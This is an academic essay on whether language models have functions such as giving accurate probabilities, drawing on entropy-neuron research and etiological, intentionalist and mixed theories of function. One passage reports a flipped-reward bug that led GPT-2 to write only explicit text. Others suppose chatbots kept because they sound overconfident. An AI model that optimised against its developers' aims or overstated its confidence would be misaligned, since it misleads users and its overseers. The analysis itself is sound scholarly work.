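At each point in a text, a model builds up a list of numbers, 768 of them in the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. A step called LayerNorm rescales the list to a standard magnitude. A matrix then turns it into a score for each of 50,257 tokens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Stolfo and colleagues found that about a dozen directions in the space of possible lists have almost no direct effect on the scores, and that entropy neurons write large values in almost exactly those directions. These values increase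 the magnitude of the list, so LayerNorm shrinks everything in it more, including the parts that do affect the scores. The scores move closer together and the probabilities become more even, while the ranking of the tokens hardly changes.

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. If an entropy neuron halves the scores, the probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27. The log loss rises from 0.13 to 0.31 nats when the higher-scoring token occurs, but falls from 2.13 to 1.31 when the other one does. The neuron therefore lowers the average loss if the lower-scoring token occurs more than about 19% of the time, and raises it if that token occurs less often.

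To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed neurons at their average activity and measured how much the loss changed on 25,600 tokens of web text. They then repeated the test with the LayerNorm scaling held fixed. Holding it fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but removed a substantial part of the effect for six entropy neurons. LayerNorm accounted for about 80% of entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma.

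One entropy neuron in GPT-2 slightly raised the loss when the model was right, but kept it from rising sharply when the model was confidently wrong. Stolfo and colleagues also gave the model 100-token passages, each repeated once, and during the repeat they stopped the neuron from rising above its average activity in the first half. This lowered the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%. The uncertainty the neuron adds doesn't help on this artificial text, where the second half always copies the first, but it can help in ordinary writing, where a repeated phrase may end differently the second time.

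Later experiments support the proposed mechanism but complicate the account of what the neurons do. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, used further training to remove LayerNorm from GPT-2 models. In the medium-sized model, switching off the top three entropy neurons raised the loss before LayerNorm's removal but had no effect afterwards. The altered model was also overconfident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the entropy neurons' lack of effect is only part of the reason.

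Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, found a second effect. They gave models a false statement, such as that Paris is the capital of Italy, and asked them to complete the same sentence. A model could copy the falsehood, give the answer it had learned in training, or do neither. When the researchers switched off 12 entropy neurons in the model Phi-1.5, 2.5% of the "neither" answers and 0.4% of the learned answers turned into copies. Switching off random sets of neurons turned 0.3% of the "neither" answers into copies. The models always chose their top token, so shrinking all the scores by the same factor could not have changed any answer. The neurons must also slightly affect the ranking, in a way that restrains copying.

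These neurons are easy to overinterpret. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) treats them as evidence about the calibration of outputs, not about how a model computes its confidence while it answers. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in base models and their post-trained versions, and concluded that the neurons can't explain why the two differ in confidence.

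### Three verdicts on the same neurons

By Hurshman's argument, the entropy neurons in GPT-2 have no intended function, because the people who built it had no beliefs about them. Stolfo and colleagues found that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, enlarges the set of directions that the final matrix ignores, and they suspect that this encourages entropy neurons to form. An engineer who used dropout for that purpose in a future model would intend the neurons to spread out the probabilities, so the argument would not apply to that model.

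On the causal-role account, the neurons have whatever roles the experiments reveal. They help keep the average loss low and restrain copying. In the model without LayerNorm, the top three no longer help keep the loss low, but this account doesn't count that as a malfunction. Stolfo and colleagues write that these neurons "serve a calibration function", and the measurements support this if "function" means a causal role. But switching a neuron off shows only what it does, so the stronger claim that it is *supposed* to improve calibration needs a further argument.

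On the deployment account, the neurons' functions depend on how the model is used. If a programmer uses it to compress text, every reduction in average log loss shortens the file, so the neurons have the function of spreading out the probabilities when the model is likely to be wrong. If someone drafts letters with a program that always picks the top token, spreading out the probabilities makes no difference, so it isn't a function. The neurons' slight restraint on copying is useful in a chatbot that should resist false statements in a question, so it would count as a function there, even if it is accidental.

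Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *INTRYGUE*, studied how entropy neurons can interfere with detecting made-up answers. Some systems retrieve documents and have a model answer from them, and developers may treat high entropy as a warning that the model is making something up. Correct answers in these systems often rely on induction heads, which copy from earlier text. Kuleshova and colleagues found that induction heads make the model more confident but also seem to activate entropy neurons, which make it less confident, so a correct answer can trigger the warning. To correct for this, they reduce the entropy score when the induction heads are active. For Llama-2-7B on one question-answering benchmark, this raised the chance that an invented answer would score higher than a well-supported one from about 65% to 72%.

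In this use, the neurons do the same thing as in compression, but here it hinders the alarm. On the deployment account, spreading out the probabilities therefore can't be their function here. It is also hard to see how they could be faulty on that account, because they have never made any other characteristic contribution to the alarm. The fault lies in combining the neurons with the alarm, and Kuleshova and colleagues could find and correct it using causal roles and a clear idea of what they wanted from the whole system.

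Stolfo and colleagues also had a reason based on training for thinking that the neurons matter. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, yet entropy neurons in GPT-2 have unusually large ones. The researchers inferred that the neurons must do something important enough to be worth the penalty. This is an argument about why training kept the neurons, so interpretability research draws on history more than the abstract suggests. The argument doesn't apply to every model. Tighidet and colleagues found that the entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B have smaller weights than other neurons in the same layer.

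## The view that a history of selection fixes a model's function

Stolfo and colleagues took the large weights of entropy neurons as a sign that the neurons do something important, since training would otherwise have shrunk them. Biologists reason similarly about organs. If an organ takes a lot of energy to grow and animals keep growing it, it probably did something useful for their ancestors. Etiological theories of function go further and define a thing's function as the past effect that explains why it, or things of its kind, exist or persist. If these theories are right, training could make accuracy the function of a network's probabilities even if no engineer cared about accuracy.

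### Wright's formula

The philosopher Larry Wright gave the idea its best-known form in the 1970s. The function of X is Z if and only if:

- (a) X is there because it does Z, and
- (b) Z is a result of X's being there.

Hearts are there because they pump blood. They also thump, but that isn't why they are there. The formula doesn't involve a designer, so it can apply to both hearts and corkscrews.

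Malfunction is harder to explain. A heart that can't pump isn't there because it pumps, but hearts in general are there because hearts pump, and the failed organ shares their function if it is a heart. The difficulty is explaining why it still counts as one. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) criticises Wright for starting from success and then stretching the account to cover failure. Wright treats behaviour as aimed at a goal if it tends to bring the goal about and occurs because of that tendency. Millikan replies that any rule about how strong the tendency must be would be arbitrary, since a mating display is still a mating display even if it usually fails to attract a mate.

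The philosopher Christopher Boorse gave a counterexample to Wright's formula. A hose in a laboratory springs a leak, and the escaping gas knocks out the scientist who was about to mend it. The leak is still there because it knocked out the scientist, so by the formula its function is to knock out scientists. Later theories avoid this result by requiring more than persistence, usually a history of copying or natural selection, which the leak lacks. The example matters for networks because their weights also persist, from one training step to the next, without leaving offspring.

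### Functions from ancestors

On Millikan's own definition, roughly, an item can have a "proper function" F in either of two ways. In the first, the item copies features that helped earlier items do F, and it exists because those items did F. In the second, the item has F as a derived function because it comes from a device whose function is to do F and which normally does so by making such items.

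On this view, a thing can have a function it is unable to perform. A malformed heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because it comes from the same line of copying as healthy hearts, and hearts exist today because earlier ones pumped. Resembling something that has a function is not enough. Millikan points out that driftwood may look exactly like an oar without being an oar, even a defective one.

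A thing with no ancestors of its own can still have a derived function. In an example from Millikan's earlier work, a chameleon's skin takes on a pattern that no chameleon has ever had. The mechanism that produced the pattern has the function of matching the skin to the background, so this pattern has the function of matching this particular background, and it is faulty if it doesn't. Similarly, the probabilities that a network gives after a sentence nobody has written before have no history, but they can derive the function of matching frequencies from the network if the network has that function.

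Neander (1991) ties function more closely to biology in *Functions as Selected Effects*, defining a trait's proper function as the effect for which natural selection favoured it. In the full definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, an organ's function is whatever organs of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes, and so caused selection of the genes for that organ. A pineal gland therefore still has the function of secreting melatonin even when damage prevents it from doing so.

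Critics have objected that William Harvey discovered the function of the heart without knowing about evolution. Millikan answers that the definition, like the chemist's definition of water as H₂O, describes what a function is, not what people mean by the word. Neander thinks the theory can also be defended as an account of what biologists mean. If Millikan is right, it doesn't matter that few engineers think of their networks as having ancestors. Neander's definition mentions genes, so it can't apply to networks as it stands, but other philosophers in this tradition allow functions to come from learning or conditioning. Justin Garson goes further and counts a process as selection if some things last longer than others, even if none of them multiply.

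Many people find one consequence of these theories hard to believe. Suppose scattered molecules came together by chance to form an exact double of a living person. On Millikan's definition, the double's heart would not have the function of pumping blood, because it has no ancestors. Millikan accepts this and compares the double's heart to fool's gold, which has the usual marks of gold but is something else. Similarly, suppose a network's random starting weights happened to equal the weights of a finished model. The network would predict text as well as the finished model, but on these theories it would have no function. When an engineer copies a model's file because the model works well, the copy has an ancestor and so can have a function.

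Nanay thinks defenders of the theory can probably answer the objection about the accidental double, but not the objection that the theory is circular. To get a heart's function from earlier hearts, we need to know which earlier organs were hearts, and the most plausible way to sort organs is by function. Sorting them by ancestry might avoid the circle, though Nanay has argued elsewhere against the main alternatives to sorting by function. The problem is less pressing for a network, because engineers can follow each weight by its position from the first training step to the last without knowing what it does.

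### Hounds, forks and phonographs

Eaton uses animal breeding to extend the theory to artifacts. Hunters bred Basset Hounds to track small game, and the long ears helped by trapping scent. Few American owners hunt with them now, but breeders still choose long-eared dogs because people find them cute. The ears have hardly changed, but their function has, because breeders now keep them for a different reason. Biologists call a trait that takes on a new use an exaptation. Millikan (2021) classes exaptations among causal-role functions, but Eaton counts the new use as a proper function once breeders keep the trait because of it.

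Eaton argues that artifacts develop in a similar way. Inventors, manufacturers and users choose among variants, and people make more of the ones that serve them well. The table fork, for example, developed from two-pronged carving forks. Makers gradually added a third tine and then a fourth, which made it better for carrying food to the mouth. A variant succeeds when people value what it does, whether or not its maker intended it to do that. Eaton admits that forks don't breed and have no genes, but thinks the comparison needs only variation, choice and reproduction.

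Preston gives a similar account, in which an artifact's function is the effect that helps explain how people used earlier things of its kind, and so why people kept making them. Neither Preston nor Eaton identifies an artifact's function with its most common use. Eaton cites a survey in which only one paper clip in ten ever held papers together, but holding papers together is still their function.

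These accounts work best for functions that no maker had in mind. Car makers installed a socket for lighting cigarettes, drivers began to plug in other devices, and manufacturers now fit the socket mainly for those devices. After 1900, phonograph makers tried cylinders and discs, then hard rubber, shellac, celluloid and vinyl, and kept what suited people who wanted music at home. Edison had planned the phonograph as a dictation machine, so an intentionalist who looks only at his plans has to call its long use for music a misuse.

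Eaton's account still depends on minds. People choose forks and phonographs because they want things, so in this theory many people's preferences, rather than one inventor's intentions, determine an artifact's function. That is fine for explaining what forks are for, but an account of original intentionality can't take those preferences for granted.

The standard difficulty for this view is the first example of a new invention, such as the failed first can opener that Preston says has no function. There was no earlier can opener to give it one. Eaton replies that inventions always build on something. Before Edison's phonograph, Léon Scott de Martinville had made a device that recorded sound but couldn't play it back, and Charles Cros had devised one that did both. Eaton's reply helps only partly, because the history of a machine that can't play sound doesn't explain why the next machine is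 for playing it.

Millikan has a more ambitious reply. A can opener that works on an entirely new principle may be a can opener even if it never opens a can. On Millikan's theory, human intentions have functions, which coincide with what people intend, and the new device can derive its function from the intention that produced it. This solves the problem by making the device's function depend on its designer's intention again, although that intention gets its own function from evolution.

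A newly trained language model is an unusual prototype because it has already made perhaps trillions of predictions during pre-training, and its weights have been adjusted in response. A prototype can opener, by contrast, has not opened anything when it is first built. If the model's training history is of the right kind, even the first language model had a function before anyone used it.

A network might also have what Millikan calls a derived function, which it would get from the program that trained it. Engineers reuse training programs that have produced accurate networks, so the function of such a program may be to produce accurate networks. This could be true even if training itself were nothing like selection, but it depends on what engineers wanted when they chose the program.

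### What training gives a language model

The philosopher Patrick Butlin uses functions to argue about what language models can understand. In his view, the parts of a system get their functions from what the whole system is for, and a state represents whatever it needs to convey for the system to succeed. An artifact's proper function is the intended performance that guided its making and so gave it its properties. A use that did not shape the artifact is only an "expedient" function, which doesn't determine what anything represents.

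Butlin applies this to GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. Its training shaped it to continue text in likely ways, so on this view its proper function is purely linguistic. Butlin argues that answering questions is not one of its functions, because nobody shaped it for that job, even though it could answer about 64% of the questions in a trivia test without seeing any worked examples. It could name the king of England before John by representing that certain sentences are common, without representing anything about kings. A chatbot that developers built to diagnose patients would be different, because it would need to keep track of symptoms.

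Suppose one company puts an unmodified base model on a medical website, and another trains the same model until its diagnoses are reliable. On the deployment account, diagnosing is a function of both systems, but on Butlin's it is a proper function only of the second, because training changed that system for the purpose. This contrast doesn't separate intention from history, because Butlin's definition requires both that somebody intended the performance and that the performance shaped the product.

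*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* relies on training more directly. It traces a weight configuration's function to its role in minimising the loss, and treats training as a form of artificial selection in which configurations that reduce prediction error are more likely to last. The paper focuses mainly on a network's internal activity, and uses this history of selection to argue that such activity could meet the demands of teleosemantics, the family of theories that explain what a state represents in terms of its function.

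The paper also considers the objection that mutations are random, whereas training moves the weights towards lower loss. It answers that both processes give a clear sense to the idea of a goal, and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. Eaton similarly argues that in breeding and design, where people often plan the variations, planning speeds up the change without making it a different kind of process. Philosophers still dispute whether training is the kind of selection that gives functions.

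Even if it is, "minimising the loss" is not yet the same as "being accurate".

### From low loss to accuracy

The missing steps are easiest to see for a network's dispositions, its standing tendencies to give certain probabilities in certain contexts. Someone who thinks that log loss gives a network an accuracy aim could argue as follows:

1. Training kept or strengthened dispositions that lowered the log loss, and weakened others.
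2. These dispositions lowered the loss by making the network's probabilities more accurate.
3. So the trained network has its present dispositions because they, or earlier versions of them, made its probabilities more accurate.
4. If a history of selection explains why something is there by an effect it had, producing that effect is its function.
5. So these dispositions have the function of giving accurate probabilities, and an inaccurate probability is a fault.

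Some arithmetic supports the second premise. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the network gives one of them the probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is a score that depends on the weights. If that token occurs, the slope of the log loss with respect to s is q − 1. If the other one occurs, the slope is q. If the token's true probability is p, the average slope is

p(q − 1) + (1 − p)q = q − p.

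Training moves the score against the slope. When p = 0.7, a network that outputs 0.9 has an average slope of 0.2, so training lowers the score. A network that outputs 0.5 has an average slope of −0.2, so training raises it. The average slope is zero only at 0.7. The average push on the score is therefore exactly as large as the error in the probability, which links accuracy very directly to survival.

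Under a different penalty, the same reasoning yields a different function. If the penalty were 1 − q(x), which rewards exaggeration, the average slope would be (1 − 2p)q(1 − q). For p = 0.7 this is negative for every q between 0 and 1, so training would keep pushing the probability towards 1. The function of a network with that history would be to give the more likely outcome a probability as close to 1 as possible, and an output of 0.9 would serve that function better than 0.7.

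The case of the engineer who gets a sign wrong and trains a network to *raise* its log loss is a sharper test. On an intentionalist theory, the network is either a defective predictor or a failed attempt to make one. On a pure selection theory, its function is to give low probabilities to the tokens that occur, and it does this very well. Many people will side with the intentionalist. A defender of the selection theory can reply that the engineer's disappointment shows only that the network is useless to the engineer, just as a well-functioning parasite is useless to its host.

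Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, offers a reason to include accuracy in a model's function, rather than only low loss. Pumping blood, circulating oxygen and keeping the animal alive all help to explain why animals have hearts. But if the lungs fail and no oxygen circulates, the heart may still be doing its job. Its specific function is the most immediate effect it is supposed to produce, which is pumping.

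An accurate probability can still get a high loss on a particular token, and an overconfident one can get a low loss by luck. Papineau describes a thirsty monkey that sets off for a stream, not knowing that it has dried up, and finds a pool on the way. The monkey gets its drink, but its belief about the stream has not done its job. Low loss on a token can likewise come from a probability that isn't doing its job, so accuracy is a better candidate than low loss for the specific function of the probabilities.

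Papineau also notes that something can have a function it rarely performs, since nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg. A network can therefore have the function of giving accurate probabilities even if many of the probabilities it gives are poor. But some sperm do fertilise eggs, whereas perhaps no network has ever matched the true frequencies exactly across all contexts. If only past successes can set a standard, it is safer to say that the network's dispositions have the function of bringing its probabilities *closer* to the frequencies. By that standard, 0.9 is still worse than 0.8 when the right figure is 0.7.

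Writing fluent text is a weaker candidate for the network's function. During ordinary pre-training, the network predicts each token of a text that somebody else wrote, and nobody scores its own writing. Its ability to write a good letter therefore played no part in selecting its weights. That ability is a by-product of good prediction, even if the lab paid for the training to get it.

Memorisation is a problem for the second premise. If a passage appears many times in the training data, a network can lower its loss by memorising it and giving each of its words a probability near 1. These probabilities fit the training data but may be badly wrong for new text that starts the same way. So some dispositions may have survived because they help recall particular documents, and the argument doesn't show that their function is accuracy about text in general.

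The other premises have critics too. If gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, is not selection, training may have built the dispositions without selecting them, and the fourth premise would not apply. Even if training selected for accuracy, it may have selected for accuracy about which words people write rather than about the world. Post-training casts doubt on the step to the network's present dispositions, since some of them may now persist because raters liked the answers they led to. Intentionalists reject the fourth premise outright, while the philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp count both designers' intentions and histories of success as sources of function. Someone could also accept the whole argument and still deny that the standard is the network's own.

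### A product line, a network and a neuron

The product, the trained network and the neurons inside it have different histories. A company runs many copies of a model and builds successors to it because customers pay. Training shapes the single network that the company then copies. Inside that network, a neuron may have survived because of its own contribution to lowering the loss.

| What has the function | Why it is there | What it is for | Is 0.9 a fault for a token that occurs seven times in ten? |
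|---|---|---|---|
| A family of models | Customers liked earlier members | Whatever customers valued | Only if it spoils something they valued |
| A single base model | Training favoured dispositions that lowered log loss | Giving accurate probabilities for text | Yes |
| An entropy neuron | Its effect on the probabilities lowered the loss | Spreading out probabilities when the model tends to be overconfident | Only if the neuron should have corrected it |

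For neurons, this theory has a clear advantage over design functions because Hurshman's argument about engineers' missing beliefs doesn't count against it. Papineau's test also helps locate faults. When Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm from GPT-2, the top entropy neurons stopped affecting the loss. If such a neuron still writes the same values, the fault lies outside it, as when a heart pumps properly in an animal whose lungs have failed.

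History can also distinguish parts that look alike at a single point in time. One example is the chatbot with two parts whose errors about the age of old buildings cancel out. If one part developed because it corrected the other, correcting that error is its function, while the other part may simply be a mistake. The deployment account has to treat the two alike. Researchers could look for the difference in copies of the weights that developers saved during training, which are a better record than biologists have for most organs.

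Eaton's account best fits the history of the family of models, where selection can favour quite different effects. Suppose a company offers two chatbots trained on the same text. One says "probably" when its evidence is mixed, and the other always sounds sure. Customers prefer the confident one, so the company withdraws the other and uses the confident one as the pattern for the next three generations. By then, sounding sure is part of why these models exist, so it is one of the family's functions. Each generation may still start from a base model whose dispositions survived pre-training because they gave accurate probabilities.

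Customers could also favour accuracy. A firm that sells forecasts may lose business if its 70% predictions come true only half the time. But most chatbot users never see the model's probabilities, so they can favour accurate ones only through their effect on the text. If changing a probability from 0.7 to 0.9 leaves every answer the same, the company has no reason based on sales to keep one version over the other, even though their log loss differs.

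The two histories can fix different functions without conflict. A racehorse's heart is for pumping blood, although the breed exists because people like to watch and bet on races. Likewise, a base model's probabilities could be for accuracy while the product line is for pleasing customers. The histories conflict when both shape the same disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "modern history" theories, on which only recent selection counts, so a penguin's flippers are no longer for flying even though its ancestors' wings were. If a company repeatedly chooses among trained versions because customers like overconfident answers, the disposition to give such answers may survive because it sells. On a modern-history theory, the overconfidence would then no longer be a fault.

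## Theories that count both intention and selection

If engineers want accurate probabilities and train a network with log loss, their intentions and the network's training history support the same function. Several philosophers think most artifacts are like this, and that a theory shouldn't have to choose between intention and selection. Someone designed the umbrella to keep off rain, and factories still make umbrellas because earlier ones worked. The mixed theories differ over how to combine the two sources, which matters most when the two support different functions, as can happen in software because of a single wrong character.

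### Functions inherited from an intention

On Millikan's theory, an umbrella can get its function from two sources. The first umbrella, like a can opener that works on a new principle, derived its function from its maker's intention to stay dry. Once people copy umbrellas because they work, later umbrellas also get the function directly from the earlier ones.

Millikan (2021), in *Biofunctions*, explains how something unprecedented, like the chameleon's new pattern, gets a derived function. When a bee finds nectar, the form of its dance guides other bees to it. Perhaps no bee has ever danced that exact dance before, but all the dances of a bee species have the same "relational" function, which is to send bees in a direction determined by the dance's form according to a fixed rule. This gives the new dance the derived function of sending bees, say, south-south-west.

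Learning works the same way. A young sea otter has a mechanism whose function is to make it eat whatever its mother eats. If she eats sea urchins, the mechanism produces a state in the pup whose derived function is to make it collect and eat sea urchins. If she eats abalones instead, the state's derived function is to make the pup eat abalones.

An engineer's intention can also be relational. If the engineer wants each probability to match the token's frequency in similar contexts, the output for a token with a frequency of 0.7 has the derived function of being 0.7. But Millikan warns against treating derived functions as new ones, because they are only the old relational function applied in new circumstances. They therefore can't require more of an output than the original intention did.

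Some philosophers, including Preston, think the notion of a derived function is confused. In *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, Roloff replies that the critics have misunderstood the notion and that no theory based on selected effects can do without it. *Purposes, Parts, and Persons* (2020) makes a narrower objection, accepting that intentions and the brain mechanisms behind them plausibly both have functions but denying that intentions are purposeful *only* because of their biological function. This dispute is about where the engineers' purposes ultimately come from. Both sides can agree that, given those purposes, an inaccurate probability is a fault.

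### One function with two aspects

Artiga, in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, objects that Millikan's umbrella has two functions with exactly the same content. Artiga proposes a single function with two aspects. An effect F of an artifact x is a paradigm case of artifact function if and only if:

1. x belongs to a type, and people have reproduced things of that type partly because they did F.
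2. Some agent with control over x designs it, produces it or intends to use it for F.

Umbrellas and hammers meet both conditions. Something that meets only one still has a function, but a marginal one. An amulet has the function of warding off the evil eye because people intend it to do so, though no amulet ever has. A totem pole strengthens a group's identity, and on Artiga's account this effect helps explain why people kept making them, even if nobody in the tribe intended it. A rock that happens to block the wind meets neither condition and has no function. The word "control" rules out idle decisions, so someone sitting in a living room can't turn the Eiffel Tower into a huge bird's nest just by deciding that this is what it's for.

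Artiga argues that the theory meets seven requirements:

| Requirement | What it asks of a theory | What meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Essential/accidental | Separate functions from mere effects | Either aspect |
| Normativity | Let a function set a standard | Either aspect |
| Explanation | Let functions help explain why things exist and have their form | Either aspect |
| Innovation | Allow the first example of a new kind to have a function | Intention |
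| Phantom | Allow functions that nothing of the kind could ever perform | Intention |
| Unification | Give "artifact function" a single sense | Treating both as aspects of one property |
| Relation | Draw no hard line between artifacts and organisms | The overlap between reproduction and natural selection |

Artiga ranks unification below the other requirements, as desirable but not essential. It is also the requirement that the theory least clearly meets. Since either condition is enough for a function, one could object that the theory describes two kinds of function that share a name. Artiga answers that concepts often have several dimensions. Penguins are birds, though not typical ones, and this doesn't give "bird" two meanings.

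That answer is fair when the two aspects concern the same effect. But if people intend a thing for one effect and reproduce it for another, it has two marginal functions, and the theory provides no way to decide which standard a particular output should meet.

On this theory, accuracy is a paradigm function of language models if engineers want accurate probabilities and labs have kept reproducing such models partly because their probabilities were accurate. If the engineers copied log loss from an old project without thinking about accuracy, accuracy is at most a marginal function. The models don't need to have beaten any rivals. Artiga thinks an umbrella would have the same function even if no alternative had ever existed.

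### Design functions and etiological functions in AI

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, apply both sources of function, intention and selection, directly to AI. To explain how an AI could be trustworthy without goodwill or good character, they propose that it is trustworthy at a task to the degree that it is disposed to meet the obligations that come from its functions.

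Artifacts often have both design functions and etiological ones. A knife has the design function of cutting because its designer meant it to cut. It also has the etiological function of cutting, because earlier knives benefited people by cutting, and that benefit helps explain why there are still knives. Each function brings its own norms. The knife works properly by the design norms if it works as its designer intended, and by the etiological norms if it works in a way that reliably leads to cutting in normal conditions.

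The design norms and the etiological norms usually agree. Simion and Kelp hold in section 4.1 that when they differ, the etiological norms override the design norms, and later designs tend to adopt them. They reason that reliable success takes priority in anything with a function, and that following the etiological norms produces it.

Their main example is a cancer-diagnosis AI with a design flaw that leaves it unable to recognise the simplest tumours. In a worse version, the design includes a line that makes the system crash whenever it encounters such a tumour. Both systems do what their designs specify, but they malfunction by the etiological norms, since AIs of this type exist partly because they recognise tumours.

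This verdict is persuasive, but the example doesn't support a general rule that selection history takes priority over the designer's intentions. The designer presumably also wanted a system that finds tumours, and chose a bad way to build one. Putting reliable success first can settle disagreements about how to achieve success, but not about what counts as success.

Accounts also differ on whose history is relevant. Simion and Kelp appeal to the history of the *type*, cancer-diagnosis AIs in general. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, gives more weight to the training of the individual system. Training repeatedly corrects a diagnostic algorithm against a measure of accuracy, and the algorithm becomes valuable to its designer only to the extent that it is accurate. For a well-built system the two histories support the same function, but a bug can make them support different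 ones.

### Fluent chatbots and addictive videos

Carter accepts the account for diagnostic AIs, whose function is to represent something accurately, but doubts that it extends much further. AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system, was optimised to write useful code. YouTube's recommender was optimised to keep people watching, and ChatGPT to converse fluently, even at the expense of accuracy.

Carter sees a dilemma here. If only representational functions matter for trustworthiness, most AIs can't be trustworthy, including both AlphaCode and the recommender. If every function matters, a recommender that spreads conspiracy theories is maximally trustworthy as long as it keeps people watching.

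If Carter is right about ChatGPT, the best-known language model does not have accuracy as an aim. But Carter's description fits pre-training less well than it fits the later training that turned a GPT-3 model into a chatbot. Carter distinguishes measures that require a system to fit the world from measures of practical usefulness. Log loss in pre-training looks like the first kind, since training adjusts the network's probabilities to fit existing text.

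In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) reply to Carter and several other critics. They accept that every function counts. The recommender can be maximally trustworthy at keeping people watching, but it isn't trustworthy at preventing conspiracy theories, because that isn't among its functions. They compare it to a trustworthy gang member who swiftly carries out a killing when the boss orders one. Moral norms still govern whether people should use the recommender and how they should change it.

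The philosopher Rune Nyrup raised the same objection and proposed another source of obligations, the norms that should govern the social practices an AI takes part in. A network could then acquire an accuracy aim from its social role. If it took over a weather forecaster's job, it might be obliged to give people accurate probabilities even if neither its designers nor its training had favoured them. Kelp and Simion doubt that the proposal solves the original problem, since the recommender may play its social role perfectly while promoting conspiracy theories. They also find it implausible that machines become subject to moral norms by replacing factory workers.

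In *The Trustworthiness of AI*, Choi questions whether having a function implies having an obligation. Suppose a bioengineer creates a human being whose mind is set on navigating vehicles, and who survives thanks to this skill. This person has the design and history that would give her the function of navigating, but she has no obligation to navigate, so it is unclear why a satellite navigation system would have one.

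Kelp and Simion answer that functions don't create an unconditional obligation to perform them. A navigation device that nobody installs breaks no norm, because the norm only requires it to guide drivers when it functions normally in normal conditions. This doesn't fully answer Choi, since the engineered navigator might be healthy, awake and sitting in a car. It would be simpler to give up the word "obligation". If the navigator gets lost, she has failed by the standard of what her maker made her for, though she may owe nobody anything. An accuracy aim requires only such a standard.

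### Two bugs

Engineers sometimes use label smoothing, which replaces the certain answer in each training example with a slightly less certain one. With two possible outcomes and smoothing of 0.1, the target is 0.95 for the outcome that occurred and 0.05 for the other. Suppose a lab intends to use plain log loss, but a forgotten setting in its code smooths the labels. For an outcome that occurs 99 times in 100, the average target is

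0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.941.

Training therefore pushes the network's probability towards 0.941, including downwards from 0.99. Each answer is better by one of the two scores:

| Output | Average plain log loss (nats) | Average smoothed loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.281 |
| 0.941 | 0.089 | 0.224 |

The engineers wanted the plain loss to be low, but training adjusted the weights to lower the smoothed loss. So it is unclear whether the trained network malfunctions when it outputs 0.941, or would malfunction if it output 0.99.

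The other bug really happened, and Ziegler and colleagues (2019) described it in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They were training GPT-2 to write text that people would rate highly when a change to their code flipped the sign of the reward, so training favoured the text that raters disliked most. A reversed reward would usually produce gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of a penalty for drifting from natural language, and the output stayed fluent. Raters had instructions to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote only text of that kind. The researchers were asleep during the run and found the problem only after it finished.

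Whether training can give functions at all is disputed. Supposing that it can, the theories give these verdicts:

| Theory | Smoothing: which output is the fault? | Flipped sign: is the explicit text a fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Intention alone | 0.941 | Yes |
| Training history alone | 0.99 | No |
| Derived and direct functions | 0.941 by the derived function, 0.99 by the direct one | Yes by the derived function, no by the direct one |
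| Dual-aspect theory, if training counts as reproduction | Each, by one marginal function | Yes by one marginal function, no by the other |
| Etiological norms override, from the history of the type | 0.941 | Yes |
| Etiological norms override, from training alone | 0.99 | No |

The last row is hard to accept because it implies that the model with the flipped sign was working properly, and was even trustworthy at writing the text its makers most wanted to avoid. Simion and Kelp can avoid this result because they require a history of benefit as well as success, and nobody benefited from the explicit text. The same condition helps with smoothing. Anyone who benefits from the number 0.941 does so because it is close to 0.99, so a history of benefit supports treating accuracy as the aim even though the training target was slightly off.

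Designers can also adopt a bug deliberately. Suppose the lab discovers the smoothing, finds that its smoothed models do better on the tests it cares about, and deliberately keeps the setting for the next three generations. By then the designers intend 0.941, and the models exist partly because earlier ones gave such cautious answers. All the theories in the table would count 0.99 as the fault. The researchers didn't keep the flipped sign, because they treated the result as a mistake.

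For a reader who knew about the smoothing, 0.941 would be a correct report in an unusual notation. Smoothing turns a frequency p into 0.9p + 0.05, so that reader could subtract 0.05 and divide by 0.9 to get 0.99 back. Bees could likewise use any fixed rule for turning a dance into a direction, as long as the dancers and the followers used the same one. But the engineers don't know about the smoothing, so they take 0.941 at face value, and any program they write to use it does so without converting it back.

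### Seedless grapes and chosen losses

Selective breeding is the most familiar case of an intention that works through selection. Sperber (2007), in *Seedless Grapes*, points out that domesticated plants and animals have biological, cultural and artifactual functions at once. The flesh of a wild grape attracts animals that spread the seeds. A seedless grape is defective by the wild vine's standard because it has no seeds to spread, but growers propagate the vine from cuttings because people like to eat grapes without seeds.

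An engineer who chooses a loss, like the grower, sets a standard and leaves the details to a process. Neither needs to know those details, such as which genes make a grape seedless or which neurons make a prediction accurate. Both can also end up with something they didn't want. A grower might want the sweetest possible grapes but have a faulty sugar meter that gives its highest readings for moderately sweet ones. After many generations, the vines would reliably produce moderately sweet grapes. The mixed theories divide over whether these grapes are faulty in the same way they divide over 0.941.

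The comparison is imperfect, though, because a vine has functions before any grower takes an interest in it. Its roots are for taking up water, whatever people want from its fruit. A network with random weights has no such functions for its engineers to redirect, so its first functions have to come from the engineers' intentions or from training.

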